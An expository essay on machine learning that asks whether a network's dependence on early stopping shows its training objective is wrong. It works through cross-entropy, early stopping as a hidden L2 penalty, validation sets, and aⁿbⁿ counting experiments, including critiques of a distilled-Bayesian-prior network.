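# Is reliance on early stopping a sign that a training objective is wrong? The argument and how to test it

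## Training objectives, early stopping and the intended solution

Early stopping means ending a neural network's training before its loss, the score that training minimises, has gone as low as it can. People do this because networks that train for too long often get worse on data outside the training set. The method is old, adds little computation and usually helps. But if a lower loss means a better network, stopping early should not help, so when it does, a practitioner has to work out whether the loss or something else is at fault.

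In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) trained networks to continue strings made of n a's followed by n b's (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on), written aⁿbⁿ. They tried 3,360 training configurations. The best network came from a run with early stopping and got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right on test strings up to n = 1,500. The best network from the runs without early stopping got 65.0%, even though its training loss was lower (0.357 against 0.358). These are two separate networks, not one network at two moments, the figures are the best values found at or close to each, and the difference in loss is small enough to dismiss. Still, the network with the lower training loss did worse on the test, and that needs explaining.

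*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent case of this pattern in a published network whose developers had trained it on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When training ran longer, the loss on unseen strings gradually rose while the training loss fell.

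### Weights, losses and data

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The networks in these experiments process a string one symbol at a time and, after each symbol, output a probability for every symbol that could come next. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The computer repeatedly calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the training data is called an epoch.

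The usual loss for this kind of prediction is cross-entropy:

CE = −(1/T) · Σₜ log q(cₜ)

Here T is the number of predictions, cₜ is the actual symbol at step t, and q(cₜ) is the probability the network gave it. The loss for a single prediction is 0 when q(cₜ) is 1 and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 when q(cₜ) is 0.5. It grows without limit as q(cₜ) approaches 0.

Practitioners often add a penalty R on the weights, so that training minimises CE + λ · R, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, Σ|w|, and tends to push some weights to exactly zero. The L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, Σw², and keeps the weights small. "Training objective", or "loss", means the whole quantity that training minimises, including the penalty.

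Another candidate objective is description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the model plus the number needed to encode the data with the model's help. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model with the smallest total, given some scheme for encoding networks as bits.

Practitioners normally split data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the network, and they leave the test set untouched until the end. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, the winning network was trained on 950 randomly drawn strings, the longest with n = 21. Its validation set held the next 50 strings in order of length, n = 22 to 71, so every validation string was longer than any training string, which is unusual. The test set covered n = 1 to 1,500.

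A network overfits when its training loss keeps falling while its performance on unseen data gets worse. It has learned random quirks of the training sample as well as the underlying pattern.

A setting of the weights is a local minimum if no small change to it lowers the loss, and a global minimum if no setting anywhere has a lower loss. Gradient descent takes small steps, so it can stop at a local minimum far from the global one. There is also never just one setting to look for. *More on fitting neural networks*, Iain Murray's course notes at the University of Edinburgh, explains that swapping all the weights of two hidden units (the network's internal components) changes the numbers but not the function. "The intended solution" therefore means the behaviour that the designers want, together with every setting of the weights that produces it.

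### How early stopping works

Prechelt's *Early Stopping* first describes a simple form of the method. The practitioner holds back some of the data as a validation set, checks the error on it every few epochs, stops as soon as the error is higher than at the previous check, and uses the weights from that previous check. This rule is too hasty for real validation curves, where the error can rise and then fall again. One curve that Prechelt plots has 16 local minima before serious overfitting begins at about epoch 400, and its best stopping point is epoch 205.

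The usual rule therefore adds some patience. As *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) defines it, training stops once the validation score has gone T epochs in a row without a strict improvement, and the procedure returns the checkpoint (the saved weights from one epoch) with the best validation score. Suppose the validation loss over five epochs is 0.50, 0.42, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.43. With a patience of T = 2, training stops after epoch 5 and the practitioner keeps the weights from epoch 3.

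Software does not always restore the best weights. In the popular library Keras, that option is off by default, according to its *early stopping* documentation, so a user who doesn't change the setting gets the weights from the last step. Apicella and colleagues also discuss a similar method, in which training runs for its full length and the validation score is only used to pick a checkpoint afterwards. Both methods count as early stopping here because both can return weights from before the training loss reached its minimum.

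The formula for the loss includes neither epochs nor a validation set, so Lan and colleagues call early stopping a meta-heuristic, meaning a technique external to the objective. They classify dropout the same way. *Dropout*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that dropout sets a random fraction of a network's units to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. Dropout is normally off at test time.

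People have long disagreed, as a matter of taste, about whether it matters that early stopping sits outside the objective. Murray's University of Edinburgh notes report that David MacKay, in his textbook, preferred to put a penalty into the cost function, because a well-defined cost function does not tie anyone to a particular optimiser and is probably easier to analyse. Murray still finds early stopping hard to argue with, because it directly checks whether more fitting improves predictions on held-out data, which is what people care about.

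### The aⁿbⁿ task

Toy languages like aⁿbⁿ are useful because the right answer is known completely. Lan and colleagues generate their strings with a simple random process: at each point, add another a (and a matching b later) with probability 0.7, or stop adding with probability 0.3. A special symbol marks the start and the end of each string. The correct predictions follow directly:

- after the start symbol, a has probability 0.7 and the end symbol 0.3 (the empty string is allowed);
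- after an a, another a has probability 0.7 and b has 0.3;
- after a b, the next symbol is certain: another b if there are still fewer b's than a's, and the end symbol if the numbers match.

These rules hold for every n, so a network either has the exact answer at all lengths or fails somewhere.

Getting the third rule right requires counting. If a device has a fixed number of internal states, say 50, then among any 51 different numbers of a's, at least two must leave it in the same state. It then has to treat those two alike, although they require different numbers of b's. A device that works for every n needs something that can keep growing, such as a counter that goes up with each a and down with each b. The networks in the opening example are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which carry a small vector of memory values from one symbol to the next. *On the Practical Computational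 Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) shows that LSTMs can use such values as unbounded counters, while some closely related networks cannot. So it is hard to blame the architecture for a failure on this task.

The next symbol can't be known during the a's, so the standard measure, deterministic accuracy, covers only the steps where the next symbol is fully predictable. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) defines it as the share of those steps at which the network gives the correct symbol more than half of the probability. In the later paper, the correct symbol needs only the highest probability. Each aⁿbⁿ string has n predictable steps, which begin after the first b and include predicting the end symbol.

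High scores on this measure can mislead. Imagine a network that answers "b" at every predictable step and never ends a string. It makes one mistake per string, and over all the predictable steps from n = 1 to 1,500 that comes to 99.87% accuracy with not a single string right. Only 100% means that the network has solved the test. In the other direction, 77.3% understates how well the early-stopped network did on short strings: it handled every n up to 72 correctly and then began to end strings one b too soon. (The longest validation string had n = 71. That may be a coincidence, since the validation loss weighted strings by their probability and the longest ones hardly counted.)

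Other measures miss more errors. Well and colleagues re-examined a network that was trained on 1,000 examples of aⁿbⁿ and had a perfect score on a test of the 25 most frequent strings. They checked whether it put the end symbol in the right place, and only there, for each n up to 1,000. The largest n it got right was 38.

*Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes early stopping as crucial when labels are noisy or inherently variable, and as having little benefit when classes are cleanly separable. This task belongs to the first group because, during the a's, the next symbol is a random choice between a and b, and a network can overfit to the random choices in its sample.

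### Identified, tied and misranked

A good objective identifies the intended solution, meaning that it gives that solution a strictly better score than every other. We can check this when we know the exact answer. If a worse solution gets the same score, the two are tied. If a worse solution gets a better score, the objective misranks them. The scores below are invented, and lower is better.

| Case | Intended solution | Best-scoring worse solution | Result of minimising fully |
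|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | 0.30 | 0.35 | The intended solution |
| Tied | 0.30 | 0.30 | Either; the starting weights or the optimiser decide |
| Misranked | 0.30 | 0.28 | A worse solution |

A single example of a worse network with a better score is enough to prove that an objective misranks networks, but proving that an objective identifies the intended solution requires ruling out every rival, including networks that nobody has built.

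The answer can also depend on which data the loss averages over. The training loss is the average over the training sample, and the population loss is the average over the whole distribution it came from. The *Optimization and Deep Learning* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning illustrates the difference with two curves whose minima are in different places. The difference is easy to calculate for aⁿbⁿ. Predicting the exact probabilities gives a population cross-entropy of about 0.359 per prediction. No network can do better, because average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

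No training string went beyond n = 21, so a network could predict b with certainty after 21 a's without being penalized in training. If one training string reaches that length, this false certainty lowers the training loss by roughly 0.0002 compared with the exact answer, but it also makes the network fail on every longer string. The training loss then ranks this network above the exact solution, while the population loss ranks them correctly.

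When a small sample causes the training loss to misrank solutions, the training objective is still misranking them, because that loss is what training minimises. One could fairly blame the sample rather than cross-entropy. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) write in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that, for an infinite language, cross-entropy approximates the true error only asymptotically, and that minimising it alone on finite data leads to overfitting.

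The gap between training loss and population loss depends a lot on how often training reuses its data. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) contrasts the many epochs and small datasets of early deep learning with large language models, which often train for one epoch or very few. When every example is new, each step follows the gradient of an estimate of the population loss. Lan and colleagues' runs are near the opposite extreme, with up to 20,000 epochs on at most 10,000 strings.

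Strings with n of 73 or more have a combined probability of about five in a trillion. Even the population loss is therefore nearly the same for the exact solution and for a network that is right up to 72 and wrong afterwards, unless that network gives the correct symbols a probability of practically zero. The exact solution has a slightly lower loss, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic would not register the difference.

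Training can end with a bad network in two ways. In an objective failure, the optimiser worked, but a worse solution scored better on the objective than the intended one. In an optimiser failure, the intended solution had the best score but training never reached it, perhaps because it got stuck in a local minimum. A stronger optimiser helps with an optimiser failure, but with an objective failure it may only reach the wrong solution faster. Test accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two, because we also need to know how the intended solution would have scored on the same training data.

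## The argument from early stopping to a faulty objective

Lan and colleagues connect early stopping to the loss in a passage on method. Nobody can try every setting of a network's weights, so they look for something easier to find: a worse network that scores better than the correct one. An objective that ranks networks this way does not suit the task, they argue, and "would lead to reliance on meta-heuristics such as early stopping". Spelled out, the reasoning has three steps:

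1. The objective gives some worse solution a better score than the intended one.
2. A good optimiser that runs for long enough will therefore end at a worse solution.
3. Anyone who wants a good network has to interrupt the optimiser, or use some other score to choose among the networks it produces.

They use this to argue against the view that networks fail on formal languages because of bad luck in training, which more data, more training steps or a wider search over settings would fix. If step 1 of the argument holds, more training steps can make the network worse.

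Abudy and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the earlier paper, take the argument further. They suspect that gradient descent may succeed only because it minimises cross-entropy imperfectly, since full minimisation would give a fully overfitted network. Some researchers instead credit its success to a built-in tendency to find solutions that generalise. Abudy and colleagues write that if an objective is wrong, "only partially minimizing it cannot make it right". They also propose judging an objective by whether training that starts from a perfect solution ends at one that is at least as good.

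### From fault to reliance and back

Lan and colleagues state a conditional that runs from fault to reliance: if the objective is faulty, people will come to depend on tricks. The reverse ("people depend on early stopping here, so the objective is faulty") does not follow from it. Reliance can still be evidence of a fault, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

odds of a fault, given reliance = prior odds of a fault × P(reliance | fault) / P(reliance | no fault)

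The strength of this argument depends on how often sound objectives also need early stopping. In an invented example, the probability that an objective is faulty starts at 50%, and 90% of faulty objectives need early stopping. If only 10% of sound objectives need it too, then needing it raises the probability of a fault to 90%. If 80% of sound objectives need it, the probability rises only to 53%.

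A faulty objective doesn't always lead to early stopping, so the absence of early stopping doesn't show that an objective is sound. A weak optimiser may never reach the worse solution, in which case nobody has to stop it. People also stop early only if some other score reveals a problem. On aⁿbⁿ, a validation set that followed the training distribution would almost never contain a string with n above 72, so it wouldn't reveal that a network fails from n = 73 onwards.

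Lan and colleagues' main evidence is a direct comparison of scores with a correct network, not the reverse inference. But most tasks have no correct network to compare with, while anyone can see whether a training recipe uses early stopping, so the reverse inference is tempting.

### Finite data

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times, gets seven heads, and fits a model with one adjustable number, p, the probability of heads. The training loss is the average cross-entropy over the ten tosses, −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). The population loss replaces 0.7 and 0.3 with the true 0.5 and 0.5. In nats, the unit that natural logarithms give, the losses are:

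| Model | Training loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.780 |
| p = 0.5 (the truth) | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The training loss ranks a false answer above the true one, while the population loss ranks them correctly. This happens in most samples. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about 25% of the time, and in every other case some false value of p has a lower training loss than the true value. With 1,000 tosses, the true value ranks first in only 2.5% of samples. More data shrinks the false answer's advantage without making the misranking rarer. The advantage averages roughly 1/(2n) nats for n tosses, which is 0.05 for ten tosses and 0.0005 for 1,000.

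Plain cross-entropy on a sample therefore almost always misranks the truth. If this counts as a faulty objective, then nearly every such loss is faulty, and we knew that before anyone stopped training early. If "faulty" means that the loss would misrank solutions even with unlimited data, the coin's loss is sound, and a practitioner who minimises it still gets the wrong answer. (Below, a "sound" loss is one that ranks the intended solution first when the data are unlimited.)

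Lan and colleagues grant part of this in a footnote. They call it trivial to show that minimising cross-entropy alone leads to overfitting, and say this partly explains why their best network used early stopping. Abudy and colleagues blame the regularisation term, the part of the objective that is supposed to counteract overfitting. In their view, the sample will always be unrepresentative to some extent, and a good penalty should correct for that. This claim is narrower than "the loss is wrong" and easier to test.

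Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, start from the same mismatch between the training loss and the population loss but see early stopping as the proper remedy for it. They add that it does not undo a poor choice of loss function. Their stopping rule follows from this view. The gradient on M training examples is only an estimate of the population gradient, so it has a sampling error. Write gₖ for the gradient with respect to weight k, vₖ for its variance from one example to the next, and D for the number of weights. Training stops when

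(1/D) · Σₖ gₖ² / (vₖ/M) < 1

which means that the gradient has become, on average, smaller than its own sampling error. From then on, most of what training could still learn is noise. The rule makes sense for a perfectly sound loss.

Training for too long can do severe damage even when the loss is sound. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied a yes-or-no classifier that outputs a probability. They generated the labels at random from a known set of true weights, so those weights have the lowest population loss. Their illustration has 2,000 weights and 1,000 examples, so some setting of the weights gets every training label right, even though the labels are partly random. Scaling up that setting lowers the training loss further, so gradient descent increases the weights without limit. The predicted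 probabilities approach 0 or 1, and the population loss goes to infinity. With a well-chosen stopping time, the population loss instead approaches the best possible value as the data increase.

One stopping rule that Wu and colleagues analyse ends training when the training loss has fallen to the level that the true weights would get. Below this level, the training loss ranks the current weights above the true ones. Nobody can apply the rule in practice, because it requires knowing the true weights, but its benefit comes from stopping exactly where this misranking begins.

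*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) proves that early stopping always helps in linear regression, on average over randomly drawn true weights, when the data are noisy, there is no penalty, and the learning rate is constant or decays slowly. This holds for any distribution of the inputs. Squared error is a sound loss for this problem, so P(reliance | no fault) is 1, and reliance on early stopping is no evidence about whether squared error was the wrong choice.

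In their analysis, early stopping never helps once the loss contains an L2 penalty at or above the best strength. That strength is τ²/(nσ²), where τ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of examples and σ² the variance of the true weights. They checked this with 1,000 images of handwritten digits as inputs and artificial noisy responses. At half the best strength, stopping early still reduced the error, though by less than with no penalty. At one and a half times the best strength, the error fell throughout training. At least for linear models, this supports the narrower claim by Abudy and colleagues that if early stopping helps, the penalty is missing or too weak.

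The pattern occurs in current systems as well as in old, simple cases like noisy linear regression. Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, can memorise their training images. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows for a simplified model that full training makes the test loss explode as the noise level goes to zero, and that early stopping prevents this explosion because memorisation happens late in training. Experiments with a larger image network also found a single best stopping time.

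### Early stopping as a hidden penalty

Stopping early can have nearly the same effect as adding an L2 penalty. The simplest case is a loss with one weight w and its minimum at ŵ:

L(w) = (s/2)(w − ŵ)²

Here s is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum. The gradient is s(w − ŵ), so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w_new − ŵ = (1 − ηs)(w_old − ŵ)

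Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs. Starting from w = 0, the weight after t steps is

w = [1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ] · ŵ

The bracket is a shrinkage factor, the fraction of the way to ŵ that training has covered. Now suppose that we add the penalty (α/2)w² and minimise fully. The gradient of the total is s(w − ŵ) + αw, and setting it to zero gives

w = [s/(s + α)] · ŵ

When the curvature is very small, the early-stopping factor is about ηts and the L2 factor is about s/α. They match if α = 1/(ηt), so more steps correspond to a weaker penalty. A loss with many weights that is quadratic splits into independent directions, each with its own curvature, and the same formulas apply to each direction. With η = 0.1 and t = 50, α is 0.2:

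| Curvature s | Shrinkage factor, early stopping | Shrinkage factor, L2 with α = 0.2 | L2 strength that would match early stopping exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.833 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.395 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.195 |

Both methods keep the weights near zero in flat directions, where the training data barely constrain them and noise does the most harm. Early stopping is more selective because it has almost no effect in steep directions.

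Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show that no single value of α makes the two factors equal at every curvature. But they prove that the weights after each step of gradient descent exactly solve a penalised problem whose penalty has a different strength in each direction. The last column of the table gives those strengths for the example. The two methods have similar errors. With infinitely small steps and α = 1/t, where t is now training time, the expected squared error in the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the L2 solution. With the best tuning of both, the ratio is at most 1.22 on average over random true weights.

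In this setting, partly minimising the squared error is the same as completely minimising the squared error plus a penalty, and that second objective may be a good one. This is a problem for the claim that partial minimisation can't make a wrong objective right. Abudy and colleagues could reply that it proves their point, since the loss as written lacked a term. I think both sides can accept that description. But it changes the remedy, because the loss needs an extra term rather than replacement.

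*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) gives such a term, a penalty on the distance the weights have travelled during training. When training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, the weights take the same path as they would without the penalty, but stop before they fit the training data completely. This requires no validation set to decide when to stop, although someone still has to choose the penalty's strength. Unlike an L1 or L2 penalty, this one depends on the path the weights take as well as their final values.

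The likeness to L2 weakens quickly outside this simple setting:

- **The optimiser matters.** With momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries speed over from earlier steps, the matching penalty falls as 2/t² rather than 1/t, according to *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (2022). Lan and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the steps for each weight. With Adam, even an explicit L2 penalty no longer shrinks each weight by a fixed fraction per step, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out.
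- **The loss matters.** For logistic regression, Wu and colleagues show that the early-stopped weights and the L2 weights can point up to 45 degrees apart, and that in the worst case the distance between them grows without limit.
- **The architecture matters.** In diagonal linear networks, a toy model in which each effective weight is a product of trainable weights, stopping early resembles an L1 penalty instead. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (2025) proves a version of this, and says plainly that nobody knows how to describe the hidden penalty in more complex networks.

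Dodier, in *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*, warned against applying linear results to nonlinear networks, where the outcome depends on the starting weights, the path training takes and any local minima along it. So for an LSTM trained with Adam, it is reasonable to guess that early stopping acts as a penalty, but nobody can write that penalty down. Replacing early stopping with an ordinary L2 term may not work, and its failure wouldn't show that every other penalty would fail too.

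### The validation set as a second objective

The usual form of early stopping brings in a second score, computed on data that the loss never sees. Dodier makes this precise. As the weights move down the gradient of the training error E_train, the validation error E_val changes at the rate

dE_val/dt = −∇E_val · ∇E_train

Training stops when this rate reaches zero. Unless one of the gradients is zero, the two are then perpendicular, so the final weights minimise neither error and depend on both datasets. Dodier also kept one training set of 20 examples fixed and drew 1,000 different validation sets of 20 examples. Validation sets this small are noisy samples too, and the stopping point varied between them. With 288 of them, the validation error rose at once and training never started. Training stopped partway with 701 and never stopped with 11.

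In the experiment by Lan and colleagues, the validation set held information that the training set lacked, because all its strings were longer than any training string. Strings with n = 22 and n = 23 carried about half of the weight in the validation loss, and those with n up to 31 carried 97%, so the loss mostly measured performance just past the end of the training range.

That is where the training loss misranks solutions. The network that predicts b with certainty after 21 a's has a slightly lower training loss than the correct one, but its validation loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to an a that occurs in every validation string. The validation loss ranks the two networks correctly because it averages over different strings. Lan and colleagues also used the validation loss to pick the best of all their configurations, so the longer strings influenced the choice of network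 in two ways.

Some of the benefit of early stopping here may therefore come from the extra strings rather than from stopping itself. One could test this by drawing the validation strings from the same range as the training strings, or by using a stopping rule that needs no validation data, like the one by Mahsereci and colleagues. Lan and colleagues included neither option in their grid search.

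The choice of validation score also matters a great deal when the training loss stays the same. Apicella and colleagues trained classifiers with three different losses on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, and varied the validation score and the final measure of success separately. They measured how much worse the chosen checkpoint scored on test data than the best checkpoint from the full run. The table gives the 95th percentile of this gap for classifiers trained with cross-entropy on the tabular datasets and judged by macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight.

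| Validation score | Choosing a checkpoint after the full run | Stopping with a patience of 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |

Macro-F1 was the better guide for choosing a checkpoint after training but the worse one for deciding when to stop. No validation score was best in every setting. Whether early stopping appears to help or hurt therefore depends partly on which validation score is used, and two teams with the same training loss could easily reach opposite conclusions.

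The second score can also be badly wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B for 50 epochs on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The validation loss typically reached its lowest point within the first few epochs and then rose steadily, while the success rate often kept improving until much later. Anyone who stopped at the lowest validation loss would have missed the best agents. In this case, people who relied on early stopping would be trusting a bad stopping signal, whether or not the training loss was a good one.

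A validation set from the training distribution may also be a poor measure of the kind of generalisation people want. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) makes this point about tests in which a network must combine familiar parts in new ways, and recommends a separate validation set for them. The longer aⁿbⁿ strings are such a set. Using them makes early stopping more useful but worse as evidence about the loss.

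### Which tricks fit into the objective

Lan and colleagues call dropout and early stopping external to the objective. This accurately describes how people apply them, but we can write some tricks into the objective without changing what training does.

| Trick | Can we write it into the objective? |
|---|---|
| Dropout | Yes: average the loss over random sets of switched-off units |
| Label smoothing | Yes: move a small share ε of the target probability from the correct answer to all answers equally |
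| Data augmentation | Yes: average the loss over altered copies of each example |
| Early stopping | For linear regression, yes; for deep networks in general, nobody knows how |
| Choosing a checkpoint by validation score | No: the choice depends on the path and on other data |
| Choosing the best random seed | No: every seed has the same objective |

Dropout is the clearest case. Each training step switches off a new random set of units, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss averaged over these random sets. Training with dropout is therefore ordinary training on that averaged loss, which is a different objective from plain cross-entropy. If a network works only with dropout, that is evidence against plain cross-entropy but not against the averaged loss.

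This different objective is not equivalent to an L2 penalty. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) finds that dropout acts against interactions, meaning effects that depend on several inputs jointly, and that neither weight decay (the L2 penalty) nor early stopping specifically targets them. Dropout also slows the learning of interactions, so combining it with early stopping suppresses them more strongly. The success of a training recipe that uses both may therefore depend on the combination.

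Writing a trick into the objective doesn't make the objective sound. Label smoothing replaces the usual loss −log q(c) with

−(1 − ε) · log q(c) − (ε/K) · Σₖ log q(k)

where c is the correct symbol and K the number of symbols. For aⁿbⁿ, K is 3 (a, b and the start/end symbol). With ε = 0.1, the loss at a fully predictable step is lowest when the correct symbol gets a probability of 0.933, although the true probability is 1. The exact solution would lose to a less certain one even with unlimited data. Smoothing may still help in practice, as it discourages extreme confidence, but anyone who wants the exact probabilities has added a new misranking.

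Reliance on lucky seeds can have causes other than a faulty objective. A random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, so two seeds can lead to different networks under the same objective. If the networks that generalise best also have the lowest training loss, the optimiser failed to minimise the loss in the other runs. If all the networks have the same training loss, the objective doesn't distinguish between them. There is a sign that the objective ranks the networks wrongly only if the better ones have a higher training loss. The same check works for checkpoints.

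### When reliance is strong evidence

Reliance on early stopping is weak evidence of a faulty loss when a sound loss would have needed it too. The experiment by Lan and colleagues meets all the conditions for this, since the winning network had a small random sample, no penalty in its objective and extra information in its validation set. P(reliance | no fault) is therefore probably close to 1, and the winner's use of early stopping is little evidence against cross-entropy.

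The evidence would be much stronger if early stopping still helped in the following conditions:

- The data contain no noise. In the linear model of Sonthalia and colleagues, early stopping never helps when the noise is zero.
- The objective already includes a well-tuned penalty of a suitable kind.
- The validation data come from the same distribution as the training data, or the stopping rule uses no validation data.
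- The result holds for several optimisers and seeds, and the networks from longer training do have a lower training loss.

Varying the amount of training data is the most useful check, because it separates the two meanings of "faulty". A misranking due to sampling shrinks as the sample grows, like the 1/(2n) advantage in the coin example, and so does the L2 penalty that linear regression needs. If sampling is the cause, then with ten times as much data the best stopping point should come later and stopping should help less. If stopping helps just as much, the fault is more likely in what the loss measures, as it might be with a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what people want. Lan and colleagues trained on samples of 500 to 10,000 strings, a wide enough range to try this, but they report scores only for the best networks.

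## Training on without early stopping

The easiest way to test a suspect loss is to remove the stopping rule, change nothing else and keep training. This takes extra computing time but doesn't require knowing the right answer. The practitioner plots the training objective and the test loss after each epoch and examines both curves past the point where training used to end.

The training curve should show the whole objective, because cross-entropy can look flat while the penalty is still falling. A second test measure, such as accuracy, also helps. In the ALFWorld experiment, validation loss rose during many epochs while the agents were still improving.

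| After the usual stopping point | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss levels off | Stopping made little difference | Whether the network fails on cases that the test set lacks |
| Objective falls, test loss rises | The objective prefers a later, worse network to an earlier one | How the intended solution would score |
| Test loss rises, then falls below its earlier low | The stopping rule ended training too soon | Whether even longer training would help |
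| Objective stops falling, test loss stays high | More of the same training won't help | Whether the optimiser is stuck or has found what the objective prefers |

A rising test loss shows only that the objective ranks two networks from the same run in the wrong order. Neither network is the intended solution, which might score better on the objective than both. If it does, the objective is right and training hasn't reached that solution yet. A finite run also can't show how the test loss would change with further training.

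### A network with a distilled prior

This test has recently cast doubt on a well-known result. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) wanted a neural network that learns formal languages from as few examples as a Bayesian model does. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. Their benchmark was a model by Yang and Piantadosi that searches for a program to generate the strings it has seen, with a prior that favours shorter programs. It needs few examples but takes between a minute and seven days per language.

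McCoy and Griffiths used a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains a network's starting weights:

1. Draw a language at random, with simpler languages more likely.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on 1 to 20 batches of ten strings from that language.
3. After each batch, measure the copy's loss on 1,000 test strings.
4. Change the original network's weights so that a copy trained in the same way would have a lower test loss.

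McCoy and Griffiths repeated this for 25,000 languages and then tested the network on 56 others. The network came close to the Bayesian model, while the same LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model. They concluded that they had distilled the Bayesian prior into the network.

Short training is part of this method. During meta-training, each copy took at most 20 steps, and training on each new language lasted only 6 to 15 epochs. Well and colleagues extended this to 5 epochs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the plain method that follows the gradient on one small batch at a time) and 50 epochs of Adam. They trained on all 56 languages, with 10 or 100 training strings, and measured the loss on a million test strings.

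The resulting rise in test loss was smaller where the training strings covered more of the test set, with correlations of −0.75 and −0.65. Overfitting to a small sample would produce this pattern. One of the 56 languages contains only the strings a, aa and aaa. Ten examples will usually include all three and leave little to overfit, whereas a sample from an infinite language always misses some strings.

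The rise is therefore weak evidence against cross-entropy but much better evidence about the claimed prior. A Bayesian model scores each hypothesis by its prior probability as well as its fit to the data. More computation should bring such a model closer to the best-scoring hypothesis, but it made McCoy and Griffiths's network worse.

The longer runs were arguably unfair, because meta-training prepared the network for at most 20 steps. With batches of ten strings, 55 epochs amount to 55 steps on 10 strings or 550 on 100. This objection is reasonable, and the method does learn quickly when people use it as designed. But the objection also implies that the ability to learn depends on both the starting weights and the short schedule, and that the prior doesn't persist without the schedule.

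### Counting with more data

Well and colleagues also varied the number of training strings for aⁿbⁿ. The F-score in the table, the measure that McCoy and Griffiths used, compares the network's 25 most probable strings with the 25 most probable strings in the language. The lowest possible test loss is 0.273.

| Training strings | Longest n in training | F-score | Test loss | Largest n with the ending in the right place |
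|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.327 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.291 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 0.306 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 0.296 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 0.295 | 45 |

The perfect F-scores show real but limited generalization. With 1,000 training strings, the network had to handle nine lengths it had never seen, n = 17 to 25. It failed soon after n = 25, and as strings got longer, it predicted the end too early by a growing margin.

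As before, this failure barely affects the test loss, because long strings are so rare. The best possible loss of 0.273 is consistent with strings that add another a with probability 2/3, and at that rate only about two strings in ten million have n above 38. Someone who removed early stopping and watched only the test loss could easily miss that the network doesn't count.

More surprisingly, the gap between the network's test loss and the best possible loss didn't close as the data grew. It was 0.018 with 100 strings and 0.022 with 100,000. If sampling had caused the gap, it should have almost vanished with a thousand times as much data. At 100,000 strings, the training and test sets contain nearly the same strings in nearly the same proportions, so the network's training loss must also have been close to 0.295. The exact solution would have had a lower training loss, about 0.273, but training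 didn't reach it.

That is an optimiser failure by the definitions used here, and the short schedule may have contributed to it. So it seems that the same recipe trained long enough to risk overfitting on ten strings, but too briefly or with too weak an optimiser on 100,000. More data did help on the related language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, where the largest n with a correct ending rose from 15 with 100 strings to 82 with 100,000.

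### Early stopping as a prior

There is a mathematical argument for calling the result a prior anyway. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, considered a linear regression with inputs X and targets y, in which training starts from weights θ and stops after k steps. The weights φ at that point are the exact solution of

minimise ‖y − Xφ‖² + (φ − θ)ᵀQ⁻¹(φ − θ)

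The first term measures the fit to the data. The second is the hidden penalty of early stopping again, except that it penalises distance from the starting weights θ instead of from zero. A Bayesian can read this second term as a prior centred on θ, with a spread given by the matrix Q. MAML estimates the centre from experience, because it chooses θ by how well training from it works on many tasks. On this reading, the prior influences the result because training stops early.

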